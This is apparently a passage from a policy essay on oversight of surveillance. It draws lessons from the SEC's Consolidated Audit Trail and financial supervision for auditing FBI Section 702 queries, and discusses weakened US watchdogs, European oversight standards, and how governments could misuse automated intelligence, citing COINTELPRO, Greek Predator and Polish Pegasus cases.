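The broker and the exchange must report by 8 a.m. on the next trading day. A FINRA subsidiary then uses the reports' shared identifiers to join them into a "daisy chain", as the system's plan calls it, and gives the chain one number. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that the chain also covers changes and cancellations, which an older system for requesting trade records leaves out. Investigators need these to catch "spoofing", in which a trader places orders and cancels them to give a false impression of demand.

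Surveillance software might then flag the engineer's purchase because it came just before the news. CAT doesn't contain the engineer's name, but it gives each customer a code that stays the same at every broker, so an investigator can see whether the same person bought more shares through two other brokers. To identify that person, the investigator has to ask a broker, and brokers have ten business days to answer requests made through the older system.

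In 2024 the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) took in 154 trillion events, or about 611 billion per trading day. The SEC had about 4,200 employees in spring 2025 and FINRA has roughly 4,000, most of whom do other work. Even if all of them only read events, each would have to read about 75 million a day. Software therefore has to do nearly all the checking and be extremely accurate. If it wrongly flagged only one event in a billion, staff would still get about 600 false alarms a day.

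An SEC proposal of November 2026 would require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). If the 2024 events had been spread evenly over a trading day of six and a half hours, about 1.3 million would have happened every 50 milliseconds. Timestamps alone can't put that many events in order, so the shared identifiers are essential.

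### What it costs and who controls it

In 2016 the SEC expected the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) to cost about $55.8 million a year, but its operators initially approved a budget of more than $248 million for 2025. One reason is that CAT was planned for 14.6 trillion records a year, less than a tenth of the 2024 volume. Trading firms' computers constantly update the prices they offer, and the number of options quotes on a typical day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. An intelligence overseer could face similar growth in records and costs if agencies let AI agents run searches, because the agencies would decide how many AI agents to run and the overseer would have to record every search.

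The 2026 budget is about $156 million, partly because the SEC let the operators drop some requirements. At the 2024 volume, that is about a dollar per million events. At that rate, storing the FBI's three million U.S.-person queries from 2021 would cost about three dollars. A small secret system would cost far more per entry because its fixed costs would be spread over fewer entries, but the price of storage clearly doesn't justify keeping a poor log.

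The exchanges and FINRA own CAT jointly. Each has one vote, and FINRA has complained that four groups of exchanges control 21 of the 27 votes. Brokers pay part of the cost but have no vote. FINRA (2026) calls CAT essential, but attributes much of its cost and complexity to the SEC's original rule and to the requirement that the SEC approve changes.

Funding for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) has been in dispute for years. A federal appeals court struck down one funding plan in 2025, and SIFMA's *Prohibition on the Use of Reserve Funds by the Consolidated Audit Trail* argued that the ruling also barred the operators from spending their reserves of about $125 million. SIFMA represents brokers, who had paid some of that money. In March 2026 the SEC approved a new plan, which charges a third of the cost each to the exchanges and FINRA together, buyers' brokers, and sellers' brokers. The American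 Securities Association, another industry group, challenged it in court the same month. The plan lets CAT bill brokers only until March 2028.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over CAT and fund it with money from Congress. The plan aims to cut annual operating costs by more than $100 million, according to *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026). Legis1 reports that Nasdaq, Cboe, Citadel and SIFMA had all supported funding by Congress. They or their members would otherwise pay for it. The public can comment until 25 January 2027.

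The change would make one public body answerable for CAT, but it would also let Congress underfund the system in a yearly budget. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation points out that the exchanges and FINRA now set the budget, which takes effect unless the SEC objects. An intelligence overseer would face a harder version of this choice, because it can hardly let the agencies it watches own its database.

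### Whether suptech changes what firms do

The best direct evidence comes from Brazil. In *The disciplining effect of bank supervision*, Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik (2025) used internal central bank data to study how banks behaved after the central bank had used suptech (supervisory technology) on them. The banks revealed inconsistencies in their risk reporting and cut lending to less creditworthy firms. The second result is more persuasive because a bank can correct its reports without changing anything else.

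Degryse and colleagues attribute the effect to "moral suasion", meaning that the banks became more careful once they learned what the regulator expected and how much it could see. If that is right, an overseer's software can be useful even when it catches few people. Consistent with this, FBI employees searched less once they knew auditors would read every query about an American. Caution can also do harm, since some of the firms that lost credit may have been sound.

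The study covers one country, and one of its three authors works at the central bank that ran the tool. The study also can't show whether banks will eventually learn to take the same risks in a form the tool doesn't detect.

Tax audits suggest that people misreport much less income when a second party reports the same facts. The US Internal Revenue Service audits random taxpayers to estimate how much income people misreport. For 2014 to 2016, it estimated that people misreported 6% of income such as interest and dividends, which banks and companies report separately, and 55% of income that hardly anyone else reports. The gap is too large to dismiss, though people with the second kind of income may also differ in other ways, such as running their own businesses.

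In December 2022 the SEC charged Lawrence Billimek, a trader at a large asset manager, with tipping off an outside trader about the firm's coming orders, and said it had uncovered the trading with CAT. The two made at least $47 million. The trades were spread over several years and each looked ordinary, so the pattern appeared only when software linked them to the asset manager's orders. An employee who misuses an intelligence database a little at a time might be caught the same way, if the log allowed such links.

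### The warnings about Bernard Madoff

Bernard Madoff ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, paying old clients with new clients' money and sending them statements of trades he had never made. When he confessed in December 2008, the statements showed a total of about $65 billion. The SEC had received six substantial complaints about him since 1992 and had conducted three examinations and two investigations. But it never checked with an independent party whether the trades had taken place, according to *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), by the SEC's inspector general at the time.

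One set of complaints came from Harry Markopolos, an analyst whose employer had asked him to copy Madoff's returns. In 2005 he sent the SEC a memo with about 30 warning signs. One was that Madoff's supposed strategy would have needed more options than existed on the exchange, which Markopolos had worked out from public figures with simple arithmetic.

The volume of data was part of the reason the SEC failed to catch Bernard Madoff's fraud. SEC examiners in Washington drafted a letter asking FINRA's predecessor for Madoff's trading records, but never sent it because they thought the records would take too long to review. With the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), they could now look up his firm's trades themselves. The SEC's New York office was examining the same business at about the same time, and the two offices learned of each other's work from Madoff.

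But most of the failure had little to do with volume. In May 2006 Madoff gave investigators his account number at the central depository that holds most American shares. He later told Kotz that he had expected them to call the depository on Monday and find him out, but they did not call. The staff were inexperienced with this kind of fraud and accepted evasive answers from a famous man.

CAT alone would not have flagged Madoff's fraud either. He never made the trades he reported to clients, and software that looks for unusual events may not notice missing ones. Someone would have had to compare CAT's records with his clients' statements, which CAT doesn't contain. Software that checks the FBI's query log may also miss searches that were never logged.

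Regulators have since improved their tools, but they still tend to leave warnings unresolved. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its Federal Reserve supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The supervisors had found many of the bank's weaknesses but moved too slowly to make it fix them.

### What carries over to intelligence agencies

The regulator's separate record is the easiest part of financial supervision to copy. Brokers' reports reach the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) by the morning after a trade, so a broker can't secretly change them once an investigator asks about them. An intelligence agency's systems could likewise send each day's log to a court or inspector before anyone knows which entries will matter. The FBI's weekly logs to the Justice Department are a first step toward this.

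Financial supervision's second source of records is much harder to copy in intelligence oversight. An order that a broker hides may still appear in the exchange's records, but only the FBI records its employees' searches. At the collection stage, communications companies know which accounts they have handed over, so each could give the court a confidential list to compare with the agency's list of targets. This would reveal targets missing from the agency's list, but it would not help with searches of data the agency already has.

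Reporting is compulsory in both fields, but brokers don't decide what counts as a complete report. Detailed public specifications set out what they must send for every kind of event, and FINRA has fined firms for late and inaccurate reports. No such specification stopped the FBI's participants filter from running unlogged searches. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court could apply what is probably CAT's most useful lesson, without any AI, by approving one log format for all the agencies that use Section 702 data. The format would cover every way a person or program can retrieve a message.

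The lesson about persuasion applies less well to intelligence oversight. Brazil's central bank may have needed only to show banks what it could see, but the banks also knew that it could punish them. FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the industry. Most intelligence overseers cannot impose such penalties, so an agency that dislikes a finding has less reason to act on it.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from helping with oversight. In finance, anyone can read the SEC's enforcement cases, researchers could measure what suptech did in Brazil, and Markopolos could test Madoff's story against public figures. Outsiders can't check the NSA in the same way. Governments could give researchers with security clearance access to audit records and let them publish the error rates, which would at least show whether the overseers' tools work.

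People who lose money usually notice, and competitors may also complain. Madoff's clients were a partial exception because their statements showed steady gains until the scheme collapsed. The Ohio engineer gets no statement, so intelligence overseers can't rely on complaints as financial regulators do.

The biggest difference is that banks and brokers are private firms, while an intelligence agency belongs to the same executive that may control its overseer. The SEC isn't fully insulated from the president either, since President Trump ordered independent agencies in February 2025 to submit important rules to the White House. Still, a president usually has little stake in whether the SEC catches a particular broker, but may care a great deal about whether an inspector finds that the FBI has searched for political opponents.

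An overseer's position can affect its judgement even when the evidence is the same. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues (2014) studied American banks that federal and state examiners take turns inspecting on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. Because the schedule decided whose turn it was, the gap can't be explained simply by federal examiners choosing worse banks. Better software would not have removed the gap, because an examiner still has to decide how serious a problem is.

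Rotation might help intelligence oversight too. Suppose the Justice Department and court-appointed auditors each reviewed a random half of the 9,089 FBI queries from the first year of full review. If 0.75% of queries failed the department's review, as before, it would find about 34 failures in its half. If the auditors found 68 in theirs, the difference would probably not be due to chance, and the judges would have good reason to ask why the department was more lenient.

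### The audit trail as surveillance

A complete audit record is also a surveillance database. CAT tracks the trading of millions of people who are not suspected of wrongdoing, and regulators can search it without a warrant. The president of the American Securities Association called it "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" that exposed Americans to government surveillance and foreign hackers. *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (Randall, 2026) reports that a leak of SEC case files, which an inspector general was investigating in July 2026, gave the association another argument against CAT.

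The SEC has responded by removing personal details. In 2020 it let CAT stop collecting Social Security numbers, full birth dates and account numbers, and in 2025 it did the same for Americans' names, addresses and birth years. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent and allowed the operators to delete the older data. The SEC has since asked the public whether trading records without names still threaten civil liberties. Such records can, because the customer code still links a person's trades and an official can get the name by asking a broker. The November proposal would also move the data from a company owned by the exchanges and FINRA to the government.

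An overseer's copy of the FBI's query log would be smaller but more dangerous. It would list people who interest the FBI, with the reasons. A foreign intelligence service could use it to find out which of its spies the FBI suspected, and a U.S. official could use it to check whether the FBI was investigating an ally.

CAT's customer codes offer a partial solution. A broker scrambles the customer's social security number before sending it, and a separate part of CAT scrambles the result again to produce the code. The separation matters because a nine-digit number has at most a billion possible values, so anyone who knew the whole method and its secret keys could calculate the code for every American.

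An intelligence overseer could store search terms as codes in the same way. Its software could still detect that an employee had looked up the same person every Friday, or compare the log with a coded list of members of Congress. An inspector would need to give a reason before seeing a name. This would work better for phone numbers and email addresses than for names, because a misspelt name would get a different code. It would also do little to hide the written reasons for searches, which often identify the person and which reviewers have to read to judge whether a search was proper.

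## Why access, independence and binding powers limit what tools can do

Better logs and software help only an overseer who can obtain them and act on what they show. The overseer needs to know that a system exists, see its records, report freely, keep the job after reporting, and have the power to order a remedy. Recent American events suggest that the last three depend mainly on politics and law. The first two depend more on technical skill, and even judges whom no president can dismiss have had trouble with them.

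### Knowing what to look at

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is the best-protected American overseer. Its members are federal judges with life tenure, whom the Chief Justice assigns for up to seven years, and they can refuse to approve the whole programme. None of this helped with the FBI's participants filter, because the judges learned of it only after the FBI had started using it.

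A list of tools would have helped. A 2020 executive order has required most federal agencies to publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, but intelligence agencies are exempt. Secrecy is a good reason to withhold such a list from the public, but not from the court.

Overseers' access is uneven. The staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) still received classified material for their April 2026 report, even though the board had lost its quorum. Congress has had more trouble. Certain members and staff may now attend the surveillance court's hearings, but PCLOB found that current procedures limit attendance.

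In Europe, some overseers have lacked both legal access and technical skill. For its 2017 report *Surveillance by intelligence services*, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed data protection authorities that could check only one stage of surveillance, or had only indirect access to data, and so could not follow "the file as a whole". Lawyers also dominated the staff of oversight bodies. The Dutch oversight body CTIVD set up a network of scientific advisers in 2014, and British law requires a panel of technology experts. Funding can fix a lack of expertise in this way, but it cannot give a regulator access to a database that the law puts off limits.

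### The ruling that stayed secret

The law gave the Director of National Intelligence 180 days to release the surveillance court's 17 March 2026 ruling on filter tools, but the ruling has stayed secret past the 13 September deadline, as Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*. The administration had met the same deadline the year before.

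The privacy group EPIC requested the ruling under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 October. About a week later, the director's office agreed to fast-track the request, but it did not answer EPIC's emails of 30 October and 16 November, according to Rijo's *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (2026). EPIC sued on 24 November. Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff had already called the secrecy illegal. They asked Director Jay Clayton and Attorney General Todd Blanche to explain it and name the officials responsible by 6 November, according to VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026).

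Neither official appears to have given a public reason. There could be an innocent one, since the ruling describes secret tools and the government reportedly appealed against it. But the law already lets the director withhold a ruling on national security grounds if the Attorney General publishes an unclassified summary of its legal interpretation, and there is no sign that they have done this.

The delay matters more than usual because Congress is deciding whether to revive Section 702. EPIC calls the court's order the only legal document keeping the programme running. Lawmakers who have read the ruling can't quote it in public debate, and those who haven't must rely on talking points and press reports.

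The judges have only limited control over publication. Under the court's rules, the judge who wrote an opinion can ask for it to be published and the presiding judge can order publication, but the court may first send the opinion to the executive branch to black out classified passages. Similarly, Britain's prime minister can leave sensitive material out of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's published annual report.

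PCLOB began with less freedom to report than it has now. Congress created it in 2004 as part of the president's office. In 2007 one member, Lanny Davis, resigned after the White House made more than 200 changes to the board's first report. Congress made the board an independent agency later that year.

### How the privacy board lost its quorum

PCLOB has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. On 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump's inauguration, the White House emailed two of its three Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, telling them to resign within two days or lose their posts. They refused, and Trump dismissed them. He also removed the third, Sharon Bradford Franklin, who chaired the board. The only member left was Beth Williams, a Republican, so the board lacked a quorum.

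The board's last major vote shows why its membership matters. In 2023 a majority of three recommended that the government get the surveillance court's approval before reading the results of most searches for Americans. Williams dissented, and Trump later removed all three members of the majority.

LeBlanc and Felten sued, arguing that the dismissals were meant to deny the board a quorum and keep Congress and the public uninformed. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled that Congress had implicitly protected the members from dismissal without cause, and ordered the board to treat them as members again. Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* gives the history of the case.

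An appeals court suspended Walton's order on 1 July. In *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), three D.C. Circuit judges found that the government would probably win because the board's statute does not restrict the president's power to dismiss members. Courts have occasionally inferred such a restriction for bodies that decide cases, but this board only analyses and advises. The judges also held that voters lose some control over the government when courts prevent the president from dismissing appointees. The board's loss of a quorum did not change their decision, because the Supreme Court had allowed dismissals at two other agencies despite the same argument.

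The argument about voters is serious, but it fits officials who carry out the president's policies better than it fits a board that has to tell Congress how the president's agencies treat people's privacy. Eleven lawmakers made a similar point in a brief, arguing that Congress had deliberately put the board outside White House control, according to MLex's *President shouldn't be able to remove PCLOB members at will* (2025). The government's reading of the text is still simpler. The 2004 law said members served at the president's pleasure, and Congress dropped those words in 2007 without adding any protection against removal.

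In June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned the 91-year-old precedent that had let Congress protect members of independent agencies, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Before that, Congress might have protected the board's members by adding one clear sentence to its statute. That sentence may now be unconstitutional, though LeBlanc and Felten can still argue that a purely advisory board is different. Their case was undecided in mid-November, when James (2026) urged the appeals court to side with them in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*.

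Even a final victory in 2025 would not have given the board a quorum for its April 2026 report. Felten's term had expired, and he could stay only until 29 January 2026 while waiting for a successor. After that, LeBlanc and Williams would have been the only members unless the president had nominated someone and the Senate had confirmed them. A president can therefore disable the board by leaving seats empty. Hendrix's *Watching the Watchers* quotes Williams pointing out that the board also had only one member in 2017 and 2018 and two in 2021 and 2022. She said its work continues with one member.

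Other American overseers are also easy to remove. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were illegal, but did not reinstate the inspectors general, because Trump could have given notice and dismissed them again. The Justice Department's inspector general, whose office later reported on the FBI's searches, was not dismissed. The FBI's auditors have even less protection, since the FBI itself could propose folding their office into another division.

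### What the board's staff could still do

The April 2026 report shows that Williams had a point. The board still had a quorum when it approved the project in December 2024, and a policy from that October allowed staff to publish without a vote. The staff concluded that all three branches of government scrutinise the programme and that the 2024 reforms appear to be working. They had good evidence, including the lawyers' approvals and double audits of FBI searches. Compliance with the surveillance rules now also affects field office leaders' bonuses and promotion prospects.

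The staff judged the programme by the rules the court had approved in 2025. Their report came out on 2 April 2026, 16 days after the court's secret ruling on filters. The staff found that the FBI's earlier filter had probably posed little risk to privacy, because an analyst using it would mostly have seen messages that the original search had already returned.

That is a fair answer about how many extra messages analysts saw, but it does not address the concern that an analyst could single out one American's messages without giving a reason. Members who had voted for court approval of such searches would probably have raised that concern, and a full board could have published their dissent.

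Scrutiny by three branches is also weaker than it sounds, because the court gets most of its facts from the executive and Congress relies on the executive to release the court's rulings.

### Findings that an agency can ignore

PCLOB and the inspectors general can only recommend changes. The surveillance court can order changes, but they may take effect slowly. Under the law in force in April 2026, the government could continue collection while it appealed a ruling, and the appeals court had 60 days to decide whether the changes had to start during the appeal.

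A Dutch case shows the difference a binding order can make. In 2020 CTIVD had the access and technical skill to find that the two intelligence services were unlawfully keeping bulk datasets, but the ministers responsible declined to follow its recommendation that the services destroy the data. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom then complained to CTIVD's complaints division, whose decisions are binding. In June 2022 the division ordered the services to destroy five bulk datasets.

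The Netherlands also has a separate committee, the TIB, that reviews the most intrusive operations before they begin. If it finds that a minister's permission is unlawful, the permission lapses. It refused early requests to intercept internet cables because they were not targeted enough. Supporters of the services complained that such reviews were too rigid for fast-moving cyber operations. In 2024 a temporary law moved some of the checking from the TIB to CTIVD, which can now halt certain operations while they are running. The services can appeal to the country's highest administrative court. Bert Hubert, the TIB's technical expert, had resigned in 2022 in protest at the planned law.

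Britain and Canada also require independent approval. In Britain, a minister signs a warrant, and a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must approve it. In an emergency, the warrant can take effect before the commissioner approves it, but a commissioner must review it within three working days and can order the agency to destroy what it collected. Commissioners serve three-year terms, and the government can't dismiss one early without a vote of both houses of Parliament, except on narrow grounds such as bankruptcy or a prison sentence.

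When MI5 mishandled data, the commissioners' power to refuse warrants gave them much more leverage than an inspector who could only advise would have had. In April 2019 Adrian Fulford, then the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, said the affected system was in effect in "special measures" and warned that commissioners would need more convincing than usual before they approved warrants that relied on it. MI5 therefore had to improve its safeguards to be sure of getting new warrants.

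Canada's Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, must approve certain ministerial authorisations before they take effect. These include authorisations that let the country's signals intelligence agency collect foreign communications in ways that might otherwise break the law. In the early 2020s the commissioner approved one such authorisation only in part, so the agency could not rely on the unapproved part. The commissioner since October 2022 has been Simon Noël, who as a judge in 2016 ruled against the Canadian security service's data centre.

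None of these reviewers decides entirely from scratch whether surveillance is a good idea. British commissioners apply the principles that courts use to review government decisions, and Canada's commissioner asks whether the minister's conclusions were reasonable. They also refuse few requests. This may be because they defer too much, or because agencies don't submit requests they expect to be refused. It's impossible to tell which explanation is right from the number of refusals.

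Workload may make deference more likely. In 2018, British oversight officials estimated that they handled about 12,000 warrant applications a year (Murray, Fussey and colleagues, 2021, *Effective Oversight of Large-Scale Surveillance Activities*). If 15 commissioners shared these equally and each worked 220 days a year, each would decide between three and four a day. Hiring more commissioners, or using software to compare each application with earlier ones, could leave more time for difficult cases.

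### What the European Court of Human Rights requires

The European Court of Human Rights has set minimum standards for bulk interception, in which a state collects large volumes of communications and then searches them. In the main judgment, *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (May 2021), the Court's Grand Chamber held that states may use bulk interception, but only with "end-to-end safeguards".

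The European Court of Human Rights divided bulk interception into four stages: intercepting and first storing the communications, applying search terms, having analysts examine the results, and keeping or sharing the final product. A state must assess at each stage whether its measures are necessary and proportionate. An independent body must authorise the operation at the start, and the operation must be supervised while it runs and open to independent review afterwards.

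The authorising body must be independent of the executive, but it doesn't have to be a court. The judges set a stricter standard for the body that hears complaints, which should give reasons and make legally binding decisions, including on whether the state must stop unlawful interception and destroy the material. An advisory board like PCLOB would not meet this requirement on its own, no matter how good its software is.

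Britain's old system failed on three points. A minister authorised interception without independent approval, the warrant applications did not list the categories of search terms, and analysts could use terms linked to a particular person without prior internal approval. On the same day, the court ruled against Sweden, where a special court authorised interception in advance, partly because Sweden lacked an effective review afterwards. Prior approval by judges was therefore not enough.

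The European judges in Strasbourg also treat merely storing data about a person's private life as an interference with privacy, and they hold that automatic processing increases the need for safeguards. The American surveillance court, by contrast, found no meaningful intrusion in certain kinds of processing until someone inspects or uses the result. Under the European approach, a program that labelled the Ohio engineer's email would need legal safeguards even if no analyst ever saw the label.

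Shortly before the Grand Chamber ruled, Murray and colleagues drew practical lessons from the court's earlier cases. They favoured a full-time body led by judges, with authorisation kept separate from later supervision. They also wanted "points of friction", meaning people inside the process who argue against the agency, because overseers who deal with the same agency every day may come to share its views.

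These standards do not bind the United States, and they work slowly even in Europe. The first applicants in *Big Brother Watch* applied to the court in 2013, and by the time they won, Britain had replaced the law they complained about. But European pressure has had some effect in Washington. To keep commercial data flowing from Europe, President Biden created a special review court in October 2022 that can issue binding decisions on complaints from people in approved countries. Americans can't use it, and because it exists only by executive action, a president could abolish it without asking Congress.

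### Where money would help and where it would not

Oversight tools and binding powers are much more effective together than apart. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an overseer has a 20% chance of finding a serious abuse without good software and a 90% chance with it. Suppose also that an agency corrects 10% of the abuses reported by an overseer who can only advise, but 80% of those that an overseer with binding powers orders it to correct. The chance that an abuse is both found and corrected is then 2% with neither, 9% with software alone, 16% with binding powers alone, and 72% with both.

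| Chance that an abuse is found and corrected | Overseer can only advise | Overseer can give orders |
|---|---|---|
| Without good software | 2% | 16% |
| With good software | 9% | 72% |

The software adds seven percentage points for the adviser and 56 for the overseer who can give orders. The tools are therefore useful even though politics matters more, but most of their value would be wasted on a body that cannot give orders.

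Money could pay for engineers, complete logs and an up-to-date list of systems. Ten engineers at $250,000 each would cost $2.5 million a year, or about 0.0025% of an American intelligence budget of more than $100 billion. Legislators would still have to approve the money and give the engineers a right to inspect live systems. An agency that wants to avoid scrutiny may resist the right of access more than the cost.

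The Supreme Court's June ruling made it harder to protect watchdogs in the United States from dismissal. Congress could place a watchdog in its own branch, like the GAO, whose head serves a 15-year term and can't be removed by the president. But the Court held in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so such a watchdog could inspect and report but probably not give agencies orders. Federal judges are the clearest example of officials who can have both secure jobs and binding powers. The best place for the ten engineers may therefore be the surveillance court, where they could inspect systems for the judges, who could act on the findings.

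Legal duties also need consequences. The 180-day deadline for releasing rulings is already law, but the only consequence the government has faced for missing it so far is a lawsuit. If Congress renews Section 702, it could bar the court from approving another year of surveillance until the government publishes the previous year's ruling or the summary that the law allows instead. That would give the intelligence agencies their own reason to want the ruling released on time.

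## How a government could use automated intelligence to stay in power

Oversight is weakest when the abuse comes from the head of government, who can often dismiss or ignore the overseers. To use surveillance to stay in power, a government would have to identify its opponents, learn their plans and weaknesses, act against some of them, hide the pattern, and stop anyone from exposing it. With software, the first two steps take very little effort. A government is more likely to fail at the later steps, which still depend largely on people such as tax officials, prosecutors and judges.

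### What the FBI did with paper files

The best-documented American case is COINTELPRO ("counterintelligence program"), which the FBI ran from 1956 to 1971. Its targets included the Communist Party, the Ku Klux Klan, Black activists and student protesters. The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976), a Senate staff study, lists "maintaining the existing social and political order" among the programme's purposes, alongside protecting national security and preventing violence.

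The FBI sent anonymous letters to get activists fired and break up their marriages. It obtained one target's tax returns and tried to provoke an audit to keep a protest leader away from the Democratic convention. It hid microphones in Martin Luther King's hotel rooms and mailed him a recording with a note. He took the note as a threat to release the recording unless he killed himself. According to the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), the FBI feared that King might abandon non-violence and unite the Black nationalist movement.

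Every administration from Franklin Roosevelt's to Richard Nixon's let agencies handle political intelligence. Lyndon Johnson had the FBI check its files on the staff of Barry Goldwater, his opponent in 1964, and received reports from electronic surveillance of that year's Democratic convention. Nixon's wiretaps gave the White House information about a Supreme Court justice.

The checks on US intelligence agencies at the time mostly failed. The FBI had needed the Attorney General's written approval for warrantless wiretaps since 1940, but it often skipped this step or got approval afterwards. Congress seldom asked what the agencies did with the money it gave them. In 1970 the heads of the FBI and the CIA signed a document for President Nixon that falsely stated the illegal opening of mail had stopped and proposed resuming it. Nixon agreed, then changed his mind five days later, but the CIA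 kept opening letters anyway.

COINTELPRO ended soon after activists burgled a small FBI office in Pennsylvania in March 1971 and sent its files to newspapers. Many victims had suspected the FBI, but few people believed them. Senator Philip Hart, a member of the Senate committee that later investigated the FBI, said members of his family had told him for years what the FBI was doing, and he had assured them they were wrong.

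### What software changes at each step

| Step | How agencies did it in the 1960s | What software makes cheaper | Check that would have to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify opponents | Agents at meetings, card indexes | Sorting a whole population by inferred opinions | Limits on which data officials may search, and why |
| Learn plans and weaknesses | Informants, microphones, opened mail | Summarising one person's messages, movements and purchases | Warrants and audits of searches |
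| Act selectively | Forged letters, tax audits | Choosing whom to audit or stop, and producing fakes | Courts, and officials who refuse |
| Hide the pattern | Secret files, false reports to superiors | Writing a plausible reason for each decision | Auditors who compare how people are treated |
| Stop exposure | Pressure on editors and employers | Tracing leaks and recognising anonymous writers by their style | Protection for overseers, whistleblowers and journalists |

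The savings are largest at the first two steps. During the Vietnam war the Army ran some 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, according to Just Security. An agency that wanted to read 250,000 words written by each of 100,000 people would need about 1,040 people reading 250 words a minute for a full year. At $100,000 each, they would cost $104 million. If a language model could read a million words for 20 cents, the same job would cost $5,000. Even at ten times that assumed price, the model would be about 2,000 times cheaper.

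A government that wants to intimidate people can also tolerate errors that would ruin an honest investigation. Suppose a country has 260 million adults, and one in 1,000 of them organises protests. A model that recognises 90% of the organisers but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would produce a list of about 2.8 million people, of whom only one in 12 would be an organiser. The list would be useless in court, but officials could still use it to decide whom to question at the border, and the mistakes might even frighten more people into silence.

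Acting against people used to be slow. The FBI had more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files at its headquarters but approved only 2,370 COINTELPRO actions in 15 years. A language model could write thousands of forged letters in an afternoon, and other software can fake a voice or a video. But an official still has to order an audit or an arrest, and sometimes a judge has to approve it.

Suppose the tax authority normally audits 1% of taxpayers but secretly raises the rate to 3% for 10,000 critics of the government. It would audit 300 of them instead of 100. None of the 300 could prove from their own case that they were targeted, because a third of them would have faced an audit anyway. But an inspector with the list of critics and the list of audits would see the pattern, since chance would almost never produce more than about 130 audits. Automation makes this comparison easy for overseers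 too, but only if they can get both lists.

### Greece and Poland

In 2022, Greek financial journalist Thanasis Koukakis and opposition party leader Nikos Androulakis said the state had spied on them with Predator, software that can read a phone's contents. Greece's intelligence service, EYP, had also placed conventional wiretaps on both men's phones. Predator later turned up on dozens of phones, and the head of EYP and the prime minister's chief of staff lost their jobs, according to The Straits Times' *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages* (2026). Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis, whose office supervised EYP, called the tapping of Androulakis a mistake and denied political involvement.

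Until March 2021, people in Greece could ask the independent communications privacy authority, ADAE, whether the state had tapped them, once the surveillance had ended. Parliament then removed this right in national security cases, so opposition leader Nikos Androulakis could not see ADAE's file on him in 2022. In April 2024 the country's highest administrative court found the ban unconstitutional (Human Rights Watch, *Greek Court Deems Surveillance Powers Unconstitutional*, 2024). The intelligence service, EYP, still refused to give ADAE the file, according to The Press Project's *Sophie in ‘t Veld criticises Greek Government*.

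The tools of ADAE, Greece's communications privacy authority, were improving while officials limited its powers. It had kept surveillance orders only on paper, but according to in.gr (2022) it was getting an archive that could automatically check whether a phone number was on the list of the police or EYP, the national intelligence service. The journalist Michalopoulos reported that in January 2023 the chief prosecutor ruled that ADAE could not audit phone companies to find out whom EYP was tapping, and threatened its members with prosecution. ADAE's former president, Christos Rammos, has also said that the authority was underfunded and that board members were replaced late at night, just before decisions that could have penalised EYP. To Vima's *Greek Watchdog Flags Surge in Wiretaps Without Judicial Scrutiny* reports 8,262 national security interceptions in 2024, up from 6,727 the year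 before.

The courts have punished the sellers of the spyware, but nobody in government. In February 2026 a court convicted Tal Dilian, founder of the company behind Predator, and three others of breaching the confidentiality of personal data. Dilian, whose appeal was due in December, says the technology went only to governments. *Predator Spyware Case Reopening Sought After Founder's Israeli Court Admission* (Carassava, 2026) reports that in July a lawyer for the victims asked prosecutors to reopen the wider case because Dilian had told an Israeli court that he sold Predator to the Greek authorities. On 17 November the Supreme Court prosecutor's office shelved a separate complaint in which an EYP officer alleged espionage (Κοντοπούλου, *Υποκλοπές*, 2026). Koukakis has taken Greece to the European Court of Human Rights for failing to investigate properly (Dnews, *Greek Predator Spyware Case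 Moves to European Human-Rights Court*, 2026).

Nobody has publicly proved that the Greek government ordered the Predator attacks. A European Parliament inquiry thought that Greek spyware use did "not seem to be part of an integral authoritarian strategy". But it described Poland's use of Pegasus, a similar product, as part of a system "designed to keep the ruling majority and the government in power", according to the European Parliament's *Spyware*.

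Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that examines phones for spyware, found that someone had hacked Krzysztof Brejza's phone 33 times in 2019, mostly while he was running the Polish opposition's election campaign. The opposition-controlled Senate opened an inquiry, but it could not compel witnesses. The more powerful lower house opened its own only after the ruling party lost its majority in October 2023. The surveillance may have contributed to the party's 2019 victory, but it did not keep the party in power.

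Both scandals became public largely because spyware leaves traces on phones that outside experts can find. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted 411 to 97 for reforms that included a European laboratory to look for such traces. But a model that searches stored messages or purchased location records leaves no traces on the victim's phone. If the Polish government had used only such data, Citizen Lab would have had no traces to find.

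### The argument that automation concentrates power

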